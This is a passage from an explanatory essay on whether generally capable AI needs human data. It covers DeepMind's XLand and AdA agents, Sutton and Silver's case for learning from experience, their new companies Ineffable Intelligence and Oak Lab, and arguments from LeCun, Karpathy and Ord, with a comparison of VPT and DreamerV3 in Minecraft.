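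The agent's memory was a Transformer, the type of network GPT-3 uses. A Transformer can access earlier observations directly, whereas a simpler recurrent network compresses its whole past into one running summary. When Bauer and colleagues compared networks of equal size, the plain recurrent network failed to adapt. Giving it access to stored states recovered most of the Transformer's advantage.

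### How AdA trained

AdA's learning algorithm, Muesli, resembles MuZero's in training the agent to predict what will happen several steps ahead. From each moment t it predicts rewards, values and action probabilities for the current step and the next four, and training reduces three errors:

L_reward = Σᵢ (r̂ᵢ − rₜ₊ᵢ)²

L_value = Σᵢ (v̂ᵢ − Gₜ₊ᵢ)²

L_policy = Σᵢ KL(πₜ₊ᵢ ‖ π̂ᵢ)

The hats mark predictions, and i runs from 0 to 4. r is the reward the agent actually received, and G is an estimate of the total reward still to come. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. The target π is an improved version of the agent's current policy that gives more weight to actions whose estimated results are better than average. MuZero got its improved policy from a tree search, which Muesli doesn't use.

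The choice of training tasks was again crucial. The best method in these experiments selected tasks by regret, the difference between the reward an ideal player would get and the reward the agent gets. A task the agent has mastered has little regret, but so does an impossible task, since nobody could do better. High regret therefore points to tasks where the agent still has something to learn. Nobody knows the ideal reward for a new task, so the system estimated regret from signals such as errors in the agent's predictions.

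The system kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret and trained the agent only on these. From time to time it tried a new task, which replaced the lowest-regret task in the archive if its own regret was higher. The system estimated regret from the last trial only, to find tasks that remained difficult after the agent had had time to adapt. This method and an updated version of XLand's task filter both did much better than choosing tasks at random, and the regret method did best when the agent had many trials.

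Large networks also needed a teacher to train well. For its first four billion steps, AdA learned partly by imitating a smaller agent that had trained from scratch by the same method. In one comparison, the teacher's Transformer had 23 million weights and the student's had 265 million. After the same amount of training, the larger network did much worse than the smaller one if it had no teacher, but clearly better if it had one. A student the same size as its teacher also benefited, even when Bauer and colleagues counted the teacher's training as part of the total. They suspect that agents learn poor representations early in training, and that a new network can avoid them by learning from a competent teacher.

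### A new task, trial by trial

In one of the hand-written tests, Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent must hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. Under two hidden rules, bringing the right pair of objects together creates the cube, while bringing another pair together destroys objects the agent needs. The agent can't see the whole world from one place, and there are some drops it can go down but not back up.

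In the first one or two trials, AdA tries different combinations and either creates the cube or reaches a dead end. The next trial restores the objects, and AdA still has a record of what happened. Once it has found the right pair, it collects the objects by a shorter route and combines them sooner, which leaves more time to hold the cube and earn reward. By the eighth trial, it scores about as well as a version of AdA with extra training on the test tasks.

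Bauer and colleagues found similar improvement on over 80% of 1,000 generated tasks that AdA had not trained on. Its last-trial score on these tasks rose as they gave it more trials, up to 13, which was more than twice the maximum in training. AdA also did as well on the first trial as an agent trained only for single attempts, so learning to adapt had not made it worse at acting immediately. Another version of AdA, trained with up to 24 trials and a longer memory, kept improving for more than 30 minutes.

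To test whether AdA adapts as fast as people, Bauer and colleagues compared the two on 30 hand-written tasks. Both AdA and the human players improved with practice, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply on most tasks. But the players reported lag in the game, which may have lowered their scores. Bauer and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, in which they divided each group's scores by that group's own maximum. This makes it easier to compare how quickly the groups improved, but removes any difference in how well they finally played. The experiment is good evidence that AdA needs about as many trials as people to adapt to these tasks, but weaker evidence that it plays them equally well.

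AdA solved some tasks that people could not, probably because those tasks required difficult control of the player. People solved a few that AdA could not, including Spacer Tool, where the player has to use one object to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand's training tasks. Like the first agent's failure with chasms, this suggests that AdA's ability to adapt depended heavily on what its training had covered.

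AdA could also learn from a demonstration in its memory, although it had never trained with one. Bauer and colleagues had an expert agent control the player in the first trial, then let AdA control it in the remaining trials. AdA scored higher than it did without the demonstration, but lower than the expert. Learning from a demonstration in this way resembles GPT-3's use of worked examples in a prompt. In early tests with human demonstrations, AdA did very well on some tasks, but the demonstrations could not make up for gaps in its training.

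In a separate two-player version, AdA learned to cooperate with copies of itself. In one task the players had to pass objects over a wall, and over several trials they settled on a division of labour. The reward gave both players the same goal but did not specify how to divide the work.

### What happened at larger scale

GPT-3 had made scale the main question for any rival method, and AdA is one of the few agents trained from scratch with comparable scaling experiments. Bauer and colleagues varied the size of its Transformer from 6 million to 265 million weights. Larger networks scored higher, and the gain was greater when the agent had more trials and on the tasks where it scored lowest. The relationship between size and score was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, as it often is for language models.

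That pattern is encouraging for learning from scratch, but it covers only a 44-fold range of sizes. The largest AdA network had 533 million weights in total, less than a three-hundredth of GPT-3's total. All the networks in this comparison shared one small teacher, and none had trained until it stopped improving. After accounting for the amount of computation used, the largest network was not always the best choice.

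Longer memory helped too. Bauer and colleagues varied how far back the agent could in theory remember, from 600 to 4,200 steps. Five trials last at most 1,500 steps, yet scores on five trials kept rising when the memory grew from 1,800 steps to 4,200. This may be because the memory is partly indirect, since the Transformer can look directly at only a fraction of those steps and has to recover the rest from traces in later ones.

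Agents of the same size also did better when trained on a larger pool of tasks, and the larger network gained more from it. The smaller pool had 200 million tasks, from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, and the larger had 25 billion, from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Even 200 million tasks were apparently too few to keep a big network from learning habits that didn't carry over to new tasks.

More tasks of the same kind may not be enough, however. Bauer and colleagues compared two pools with the same number of tasks but different complexity, and found that low complexity can limit the benefit of a larger network. This matters for generated worlds, where new colours and floor plans are easy to add but every new kind of interaction has to come from the designers' rules or from other agents. A collection of human text already contains many kinds of problem that nobody had to program.

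### From XLand to other environments

Neither paper tested its agents outside XLand, whether in a different simulator, in a commercial video game or on a real robot. Within XLand the agents generalised to new layouts, new goals and, in AdA's case, new hidden rules. But they always had the same controls and the same view of the world, and their goals were always in the same artificial language. Even hide and seek, which was absent from training, was partly familiar, because the first agent had played many games in which it had to see another player, and only the exact pairing of goals was new.

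AdA could not have memorised hidden rules that it had never met, so it had to discover them by experiment. This shows that reinforcement learning from scratch can produce a general method of exploring and adapting, at least within one family of tasks. That was an advance on MuZero, which learned each Atari game separately.

Bauer and colleagues hoped that models like AdA would become a foundation for solving useful real-world control problems, with a little further training for each. The 30-minute test with the first agent gave that hope some support, but its new tasks were also in XLand. To test it properly, someone would have to put such an agent in an environment with different physics and controls, and check whether it learned faster than an agent with no earlier training.

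## The view that human data was a detour

Most of the field had turned to language models by the time DeepMind published AdA in January 2023. Some of the people who had built reinforcement learning thought this was a detour. The fullest case comes from Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. They accept that human text made AI far more general than self-play had, but argue that it also limits what AI can discover, and that the strongest systems will learn mostly from the results of their own actions. By late 2026 each had a new company working on this idea.

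### "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) argues that over seventy years of AI research, researchers kept building their own knowledge of a task into their programs and kept losing to general methods that improve with more computation, above all search and learning. Built-in knowledge helps at first, so people keep adding it, but in the long run it gets in the way. Go fits this account well, since the network that learned from strong human players was ahead of AlphaGo Zero only at first.

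It is less clear whether language models fit the lesson. They improve with more computation, as it predicts, but most of their knowledge comes from people. Sutton now says that they go against the lesson, according to Taskade's *Bitter Lesson Explained* (2026). Sutton's essay doesn't settle the matter, because it is mainly about knowledge that researchers put in by hand, and people didn't write the text on the web to program computers.

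### The hypothesis that reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the bolder proposal that abilities such as perception, language and planning can all be seen as "subserving the maximisation of reward", meaning that an agent develops them because they help it collect more reward. The four researchers, who included Sutton, all worked at DeepMind and submitted the paper about six months after GPT-3 came out.

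Silver and colleagues use the usual loop of actions, observations and rewards, but they define the environment broadly, as everything except the part that makes decisions. It includes even the agent's own body and any people it meets. An agent that learns from a teacher or in a library is therefore still learning from experience in this sense. But they consider it insufficient to copy a fixed collection of human behaviour.

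The hypothesis holds that even a simple reward will produce a wide range of abilities if the world is complicated enough. This is stronger than the claim that a designer could produce almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. Suppose an agent gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect a few, it has to recognise pebbles and find a beach. To collect more, it would benefit from understanding tides, using vehicles, persuading people to help and eventually founding a company that collects pebbles. The need for these abilities comes from the world rather than the reward, so this route to general AI depends heavily on whether anyone can supply a rich enough world.

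Silver and colleagues cite GPT-3 among the successes of predicting text, but they think prediction alone misses much of what language is for. For example, a salesperson learns which words sell by seeing what customers do, and a new disease may require people to work out ways of talking about it that no existing text contains.

Silver and colleagues also conjecture that powerful reinforcement learning agents will in practice develop general intelligence if they learn in complex environments. The hypothesis could be true even if building general AI this way were hopelessly slow. They "do not offer any theoretical guarantee on the sample efficiency" of such agents, meaning how much experience the agents need, and they acknowledge that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They treat reproductive success as one possible reward, and evolution did produce human intelligence by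 selecting for it, but that took hundreds of millions of years.

They reply that an agent can learn from more than the reward itself. It can learn to estimate future reward, predict what it will observe next and watch what other agents do, so it learns even from steps without reward. But MuZero already learned from several kinds of prediction, and its main version still needed more than ten years of play for each Atari game. Silver and colleagues recognise that this difficulty leads many researchers to study simpler problems, but themselves prefer "to accept the challenge head-on". That is a reasonable research plan, but not evidence that it will work.

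### The argument from experience

In April 2025 Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, applied these ideas to the age of language models. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that only imitates people cannot go far beyond what people already know.
2. Human judges cannot reward a good idea that they fail to recognise as good.
3. Experience improves as the agent improves, while a fixed body of data does not.
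4. Superhuman ability across many fields will therefore have to come mainly from experience.

Silver and Sutton grant that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but new theorems and technologies are not in the existing data. In their example, an agent trained to reason like the people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on the thought of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. To get from one way of thinking to the next, people had to make hypotheses, run experiments and revise their ideas.

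They also think that the human data that can still improve a strong model is running out. The research group Epoch AI projects that AI developers will have used all public human text, about 300 trillion tokens, sometime between 2026 and 2032, according to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data…*.

Silver and Sutton's argument about the limit on imitation is convincing, but it applies only to imitation "in isolation". A system can start by imitating people and then surpass them by trial and error, as the original AlphaGo did. The argument therefore shows that human data is not enough, but it doesn't show that AI could do without it.

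The point about judges concerns a common way of training language models, in which people rate the model's answers. A rater who reads a cake recipe has to guess how the cake will taste. Silver and Sutton would rather have someone bake the cake, eat it and report how it tastes. They call such signals "grounded rewards" because the signals measure the consequences of an action. Their other examples include exam results for a language tutor, resting heart rate for a health assistant and tensile strength for an agent that designs materials. If the reward depends on a rater's opinion of an action before it is carried out, the agent can't learn a strategy that the rater undervalues.

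But measurements can be poor substitutes for what people want. A tutor rewarded for exam results might prepare its students for the exam and teach them little else. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest using a second neural network to choose the reward. If a user asks to get fitter, this network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken into one number, then adjust the combination over time using the user's reports of satisfaction. Human judgement still affects the reward, but people only need to judge results, and only occasionally.

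### The example that began with human proofs

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton predict that experience will dwarf human data. Their main evidence is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

But the ratio is weak evidence of whether AlphaProof could have managed without the human proofs. A small amount of human data can matter a great deal if it gets the agent to succeed sometimes, because the agent's experience improves only after the agent itself has begun to improve. DeepMind's StarCraft agent, for instance, learned very little without human games.

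Sutton's more radical reply is that imitation is a bad place to start. *Richard Sutton on Dwarkesh Patel* (2026), a summary of an interview, lists four things he thinks an intelligent agent needs: a policy, a way to tell whether its prospects are getting better or worse, a representation of its situation, and a model of what its actions will lead to. In this account, pretraining supplies none of them in the right form, and the most important one missing is the model of consequences. Reward therefore cannot turn a network that has learned to imitate people into a real learner.

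AlphaStar and AlphaProof don't refute this, because neither was a general agent that kept learning throughout its life. They do show that reinforcement learning can build on imitation in at least some hard domains. The reply also fits poorly with Sutton's paper with Silver, which presents AlphaProof and a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as early signs of the new era. DeepSeek's model began as a language model pretrained on text.

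Silver and Sutton do not rule out human data in the paper. They note that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", because a dog learns entirely from experience and that experience includes people. They expect future agents to learn "predominantly" from experience, which would allow agents to start from human text.

### Why Silver and Sutton think the field turned away

Silver and Sutton acknowledge the weaknesses of the older work when they explain the turn to language models. Agents trained in simulators mastered many "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards", such as board games and video games, but did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world, where there are many possible rewards and most seem hard to define. Human text contains examples of a very wide range of tasks, so models trained on it could do far more kinds of thing. Researchers then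 largely dropped learning from experience in favour of these more general systems.

Silver and Sutton think the field lost something in the process, namely AlphaZero's ability to discover strategies that no person had taught it. The new methods also made several older ideas seem less necessary. Human raters did some of the work of estimating value, and what a model already knew from text reduced its need to explore. Models that reasoned in human language also had less need for world models that predict the effects of an action. They want the field to return to all of these ideas.

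Their account makes the turn to human data look sensible at the time, since the older methods had stalled at a problem that human data got around. The case for going back therefore depends on what has changed. Silver and Sutton point to agents that operate computers through the same screen and keyboard as people, and to reinforcement learning that can solve open-ended reasoning problems. But those agents were built on pretrained language models, and AlphaProof learned first from human proofs, so the best signs that learning from experience could now work in the real world came from systems that had started with human data.

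### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to do without that start. It dates from November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026 after leaving DeepMind (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, 2026). In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first round of venture funding in Europe. The investors include Nvidia, Google and the state-owned British Business Bank, which put in $20 million (Bacudo, *British Business Bank backs UK AI firm with USD $20m*, 2026). The British government's Sovereign AI Fund invested separately (DSIT, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, 2026).

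The company wants to build what Silver calls a "superlearner". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe it as a system that will acquire everything from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." They hope it will rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them. Huang and Lin work for Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, so they have a financial stake in the ambition they describe.

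Huang and Lin's main evidence is Go. They write that removing human games and learning purely by self-play raised the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. Most of that gain probably came from a better network design. AlphaGo Master had the same design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it lost to Zero 89–11, which corresponds to a gap of about 360 points. That is a large advantage for Zero, but much smaller than the one they describe.

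Ineffable has published little about how it will train its agent. Huang and Lin write that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", and Fast AI Jobs carried the company's advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*. In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to provide computing on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026).

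Silver himself wrote with Sutton in 2025 that agents trained in simulation had failed to transfer to the real world, and the plan has to overcome that problem. A much richer simulator might produce agents that do transfer. XLand gives some reason for hope, but DeepMind never tested its agents outside it.

In September 2026 Ineffable gave the title of cofounder to six new recruits, four of them from DeepMind. Three of the four, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, and Oh will run reinforcement learning. Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, sees this as an attempt to rebuild a team from the years before DeepMind organised itself around language models. The team is a curious choice for a company that rejects imitation, since AlphaStar relied on human games more heavily than any of DeepMind's other famous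 game-playing systems, though its members know from experience how badly exploration can go without human games.

Constantin reported that the company still had no product in September. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* found no papers, benchmarks or demonstrations, and none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, gives February 2028 as its median date for a first public result and thinks games or simulated environments are the most likely subject, at 33%. The company has had its large computing cluster only since June, so the lack of results isn't evidence against the idea, but it does mean that nobody outside the company can yet compare a superlearner with other systems.

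### Oak Lab and the big world hypothesis

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's startup, to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and saying they need "fundamentally new ideas". He was less critical fifteen months earlier, when he and Silver wrote that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation.

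Oak Lab aims to build an agent that never stops learning. Most language models learn in training and then keep the same weights while people use them. A network that simply keeps training on new material tends to lose what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers this "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed want to build a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Sutton thinks language models cover roughly a quarter of intelligence.

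The case for learning all the time rests on what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's picture of the world is therefore always approximate, and the agent has to keep correcting it for whatever part of the world it is in. If the agent stopped learning before it was deployed, its picture would soon be out of date.

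The same hypothesis counts against training in artificial worlds. On the podcast, Sutton called the industry's use of synthetic data, which programs generate, "a big mistake". He said that any simulation is "microscopic" compared with the world itself, and that nobody can make synthetic data for other people's minds. The Next Web adds that someone has to decide what data to generate, which brings back human judgement. Both objections apply to a world built to teach an agent. Its designers choose what it contains, and the agent can only discover what follows from their choices.

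Developers nevertheless use synthetic data on a large scale. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released a collection of about 10 trillion. The Next Web cites a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models get worse if they train repeatedly on their own output. It also cites work by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that this doesn't happen if developers add the synthetic data to human data instead of replacing it. Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers no matter where the problems came from.

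A simulator also doesn't have to contain the whole world to be useful. OpenAI trained its robotic hand in simulation and it then worked in reality, whereas the XLand agents failed in situations their training worlds left out. These results suggest that skills learned in simulation can carry over to reality when the designers have included what matters. Sutton argues that nobody can list in advance what matters for general intelligence.

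The drawback of his alternative is time. OpenAI Five could fit thousands of years of practice into ten months because it trained in many fast simulators at once. An agent that learns in the real world gets one year of experience per year, unless many copies pool what they learn, and some experiments can't be hurried, as Silver and Sutton themselves point out with the example of drug trials. Ineffable can generate as much experience as it can pay for, but it has to build a simulated world worth learning from. Oak Lab doesn't have to build one because it uses the real world, but it needs a method that learns from far less experience than any of the from-scratch game players had. Sutton and Javed hope to have their trillion-weight mind within five to ten years.

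## The view that general ability needs human data

Many researchers doubt that better simulators or algorithms will make up for this missing experience. They think an agent needs a lot of knowledge before trial and error becomes useful, and that this knowledge has to come from people. The strong form of the view is that no AI can become generally capable without human data. The view's best-known advocates make the weaker claim that reward alone provides too little knowledge and that human text is the best supplement anyone has found.

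### LeCun's cake and Karpathy's zebra

In 2016 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), he described most of the cake as unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. The icing is supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and the cherry is reinforcement learning.

LeCun (2017) roughly estimated how much information each kind of learning provides, in slides for a talk titled *A Path to AI*. A machine that learns from reward predicts a single number that arrives only occasionally, so it gets a few bits of information per trial. Labels provide 10 to 10,000 bits per example. A machine that predicts any part of its input from the rest, such as the next frames of a video, gets millions of bits, though LeCun warned that these are "unreliable".

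In LeCun's cake analogy, the main example was video, from which he wanted machines to learn how the world works, including gravity, depth and the fact that objects still exist when they are out of sight. He did not claim that the data had to come from humans, and a camera pointed at a street could supply some of it. GPT-3 later confirmed that prediction was the most productive kind of learning, but it learned by predicting human-written text.

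Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, comes closer to the usual version of the view. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". A newborn zebra can run after its mother within an hour or so, which would be impossible if it began by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution has already built most of that skill into its brain. AI developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate internet text until it is good enough for reinforcement learning to take over.

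In the essay, Karpathy responds to an interview with Sutton and discusses the two usual examples of learning without human data, AlphaZero and animals. He thinks neither proves much, because Go is a simple, closed world and animals aren't born as blank slates. But he calls pretraining only "one candidate solution" and admits considerable uncertainty.

In October 2025 Karpathy defended the comparison with evolution in *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel objected that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must pass on a way of learning, whereas pretraining passes on knowledge. Karpathy replied that a pretrained network absorbs facts but also picks up general procedures, such as how to learn from examples in a prompt. He wanted to keep the procedures and remove much of the factual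 knowledge, which he suspected was holding the models back.

The other side can answer that if the procedures matter more than the facts, something other than human text might produce them, as training in XLand did for AdA. The case for text then depends on its greater variety.

### The exploration argument

Karpathy's view comes partly from a failed project of his own. In OpenAI's early years he worked on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It began by pressing keys at random, and rewards came too rarely for it to learn. Karpathy now considers the field's years of reinforcement learning on games "a misstep", and points out that developers today build such agents on top of language models.

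A simple calculation shows how severe the problem can be. Suppose an agent has 10 actions to choose from at each step and gets a reward only if it carries out one particular sequence of 12. Compare an agent that acts at random with one whose prior, meaning what it knows before this training begins, gives each correct step a probability of 0.7:

Random: (1/10)¹² = 1 success in 1,000,000,000,000 tries

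With the prior: 0.7¹² ≈ 0.0138, or 1 success in 72 tries

Until its first success, the agent has no reward to learn from. A simulator that ran a million tries a second would take about 12 days to produce one success by chance, which a rich laboratory could afford. For a sequence of 24 steps, the same simulator would take about 30 billion years, but the agent with the prior would still succeed about once in 5,200 tries.

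Real tasks can be worse. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, give an example from Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. An agent already facing a tree has to press the attack button 60 times in a row to get a log. If it presses the button at random half the time, it will succeed about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

But the calculation depends on its assumptions. If the agent were rewarded for each correct step and learned it before trying the next, it would need about 10 tries per step, or 120 in all. OpenAI Five's hand-made rewards and XLand's task filter made exploration easier in a similar way, without using recordings of people.

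Nor does the 0.7 have to come from people. The XLand agent got a useful prior from its training in other generated games.

A human prior can also steer the agent away from a step it needs. If people almost never take one of the 12 steps, a network that imitates them might give that step a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.7. The chance of success then falls from 1 in 72 to about 1 in 5,000, and if the probability is zero, the agent will never find the sequence. Silver and Sutton's worry about imitation concerns steps like this, which people haven't thought of.

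### The information argument

Even an agent that sometimes succeeds learns little from a reward that only marks success or failure. If p is the probability of success, the average information in the result, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the agent succeeds half the time. At one success in 72 tries, it is about 0.1 bit. The success carries about 6 bits, but each of the 71 failures carries only about 0.02 bits. For the agent that acts at random, the average is about 40 trillionths of a bit.

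The philosopher Toby Ord compared this with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, a model that chooses among about 100,000 possible tokens can learn at most about 16 bits from each one. Ord estimates that this falls to around 3 bits later in training, when the model can already guess much of the text. A model that learns by reinforcement to solve hard problems may write over 10,000 tokens before a program checks its answer, and it learns less than 1 bit from all of them together. Pretraining text is then about 30,000 times as informative per token, and the ratio rises to about 3 million on tasks that take a million tokens.

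The difficulty Ord described for language models also applies to agents that start from scratch. OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in a match of Dota 2. Without its hand-made rewards, its only feedback would have been the result of the match, which carries at most one bit of information.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may retain much less. Patel estimated that one version of Meta's Llama 3 has room in its weights for only about 0.07 bits per token of its training text. If reinforcement learning provides 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, that would reduce the advantage of text from a factor of 30,000 to about 700. Ord himself notes that some bits are worth more than others. It is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, which isn't true of the exact wording of a hasty online comment. A reward that gives partial credit can also carry more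 than one bit.

The comparison also leaves out what the agent observes. Even a small image of 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, gives the agent 12,288 numbers at every step. Most of them barely change between steps, but the rest contain information about how the world responds to the agent's actions. An agent that learns only from reward makes little use of this information, while one that also learns to predict its observations can learn from every step, even when it earns no reward.

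The information argument is therefore strong against learning from reward alone, much as LeCun had argued, but it doesn't show that the other information has to come from humans. Text does have one clear advantage over pixels, because people mostly write about things that matter to them, whereas most of the detail in an image of a forest is leaves.

Ord also suggests that reinforcement learning could succeed so well with so little information because it made agents very strong in only one narrow area. When DeepMind trained an Atari agent on one game, the agent usually found it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects that the developers had no particular interest in, from Ming dynasty politics to Harry Potter fan fiction. If Ord is right, human text mainly supplied breadth.

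### What people bring to a new game

People learn new video games much faster than agents do. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley measured how much of this speed comes from what people already know. They built a game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies, and they gave no instructions. They then changed the graphics or controls so that players of each new version could not use one kind of familiar knowledge, and had 120 new people play each version.

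| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 |
| Background looks like ladders and platforms | 4.7 |
| Pictures mislead, so that deadly spikes look like ice cream | 6.1 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 |
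| All visual cues about objects hidden at once | 20 |

In the last version, players died about 40 times on average and moved almost at random. Many gave up, so 20 minutes may be too low a measure of its difficulty.

A reinforcement learning agent starts without human prior knowledge, so removing the cues that such knowledge depends on should not slow it down. Dubey and colleagues tested this on a smaller game, since the full one was too hard for any agent they could train. They gave their agent extra reward for curiosity, because a standard algorithm had not come close to a solution after 10 million steps. Hiding the meaning of objects, their location or what the player could stand on made no significant difference to the agent's performance. The agent took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because image-processing networks have an assumption about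 visual similarity built into their design.

The experiment is good evidence that prior knowledge makes exploration faster, but the most important knowledge wasn't the kind found in text. Apart from hiding everything, the changes that hurt performance most were hiding which things were objects and making similar things look different. Infants begin to perceive separate objects by about two months and to group things by similarity at three to five months, well before they can talk. They learn what a key is for later, at least partly from other people.

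Prior knowledge about objects also does not explain the whole gap. In another simple game, people needed about 3,000 key inputs and the curious agent about 4 million. People who had lost every visual cue took 20 minutes, which at the same rate of play would be about 60,000 inputs, still far fewer than the agent needed in an easier game. They still knew about gravity and arrow keys, and that games have goals. Such knowledge helps people play faster. For example, reversing the controls raised the average time from 1.8 minutes to about 3. But people may also have a better way of learning, which is what Sutton hopes to build, and the experiment can't separate that from the knowledge they had left.

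In one last game, prior knowledge made people do worse. The screen showed a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space between them. People assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as people did.

### Minecraft as a test

Minecraft allows a more direct test, because OpenAI used human recordings to tackle it and a team led by DeepMind's Danijar Hafner did not. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make progressively better tools, smelt iron and dig deep underground, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes.

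Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used Minecraft videos from the web to train a network, called VPT, to predict what a player would do next. The videos show the screen but not which keys the players pressed, so the researchers paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train a smaller network to work out each action from the frames before and after it. The smaller network then labelled about 70,000 hours of web video with actions, and VPT learned from those labels.

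VPT could chop down trees and sometimes build a crafting table, but on average it made only 0.19 tables an hour, against 5.44 for the paid players. Baker and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. They ran the same training from three starting points:

- An agent with random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.
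- An agent that started from VPT learned everything up to mining iron ore and building a furnace, but never smelted the iron. Baker and colleagues think VPT was too unlikely to try this even when it had the materials.
- An agent that started from VPT, but had extra practice in imitating the opening minutes of the game, made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. It found diamonds in almost 20%, against 15% for skilled people with the same goal.

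Like AlphaStar, the most successful agent also needed a penalty for moving too far from the policy that imitated people. Without it, the agent forgot skills from the videos before it reached the stage where they would earn a reward.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, used no recordings. Their agent, DreamerV3, learns a world model from its own play and then practises inside it. The world model compresses each image into a compact state and predicts the next state from the agent's action. Training reduces the loss

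L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred is the error in reconstructing the image and predicting the reward and whether the game continues. L_dyn measures how far the predicted next state is from the actual one, and L_rep pushes the model towards states that are easier to predict. The agent simulates about 15 steps ahead from states it has visited. One network estimates the value of the simulated states, and another learns to choose the actions that lead to the states with the highest value.

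All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond during training. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. But even at the end of training, the agents found diamonds in only 0.4% of games. The two projects also used different conditions.

| | Best VPT agent | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | About 70,000 hours of video and 1,962 hours with recorded actions | None |
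| Controls | Keyboard and mouse, including dragging items in menus | Short list of actions, with crafting as a single action |
| Rewards | Each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe | Each of 12 items on the way to a diamond |
| Reinforcement learning | About 14 billion frames | 100 million steps |
| Length of a game | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
| Games with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% |

Hafner and colleagues also used a setting that lets the agent break a block without holding down a key for a long time. Having to hold the key is what makes a log so hard to get by chance, and removing that requirement probably had a large effect. With these easier controls, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, collected about five of the 12 items per game from random weights, and DreamerV3 collected about nine. OpenAI's agent had also started from random weights and received a reward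 for each item, but it used a keyboard and mouse and failed to get even the first.

Learning to predict also helped. On a varied set of 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the images or the rewards from shaping the world model's states, and performance fell much more when they blocked the images. DreamerV3 therefore fits LeCun's cake analogy rather well, since it learned mostly through prediction, and it generated all of its own training data.

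Baker and colleagues had described tasks like theirs as "impossible to learn from scratch via reinforcement learning". DreamerV3 shows that a long chain of steps in an open world doesn't by itself make a task impossible. It doesn't show that the task is possible with a keyboard and mouse, the controls an agent would also need for most office work. The list of 12 items also gave the agent the steps that led to a diamond, information that players usually learn from each other.

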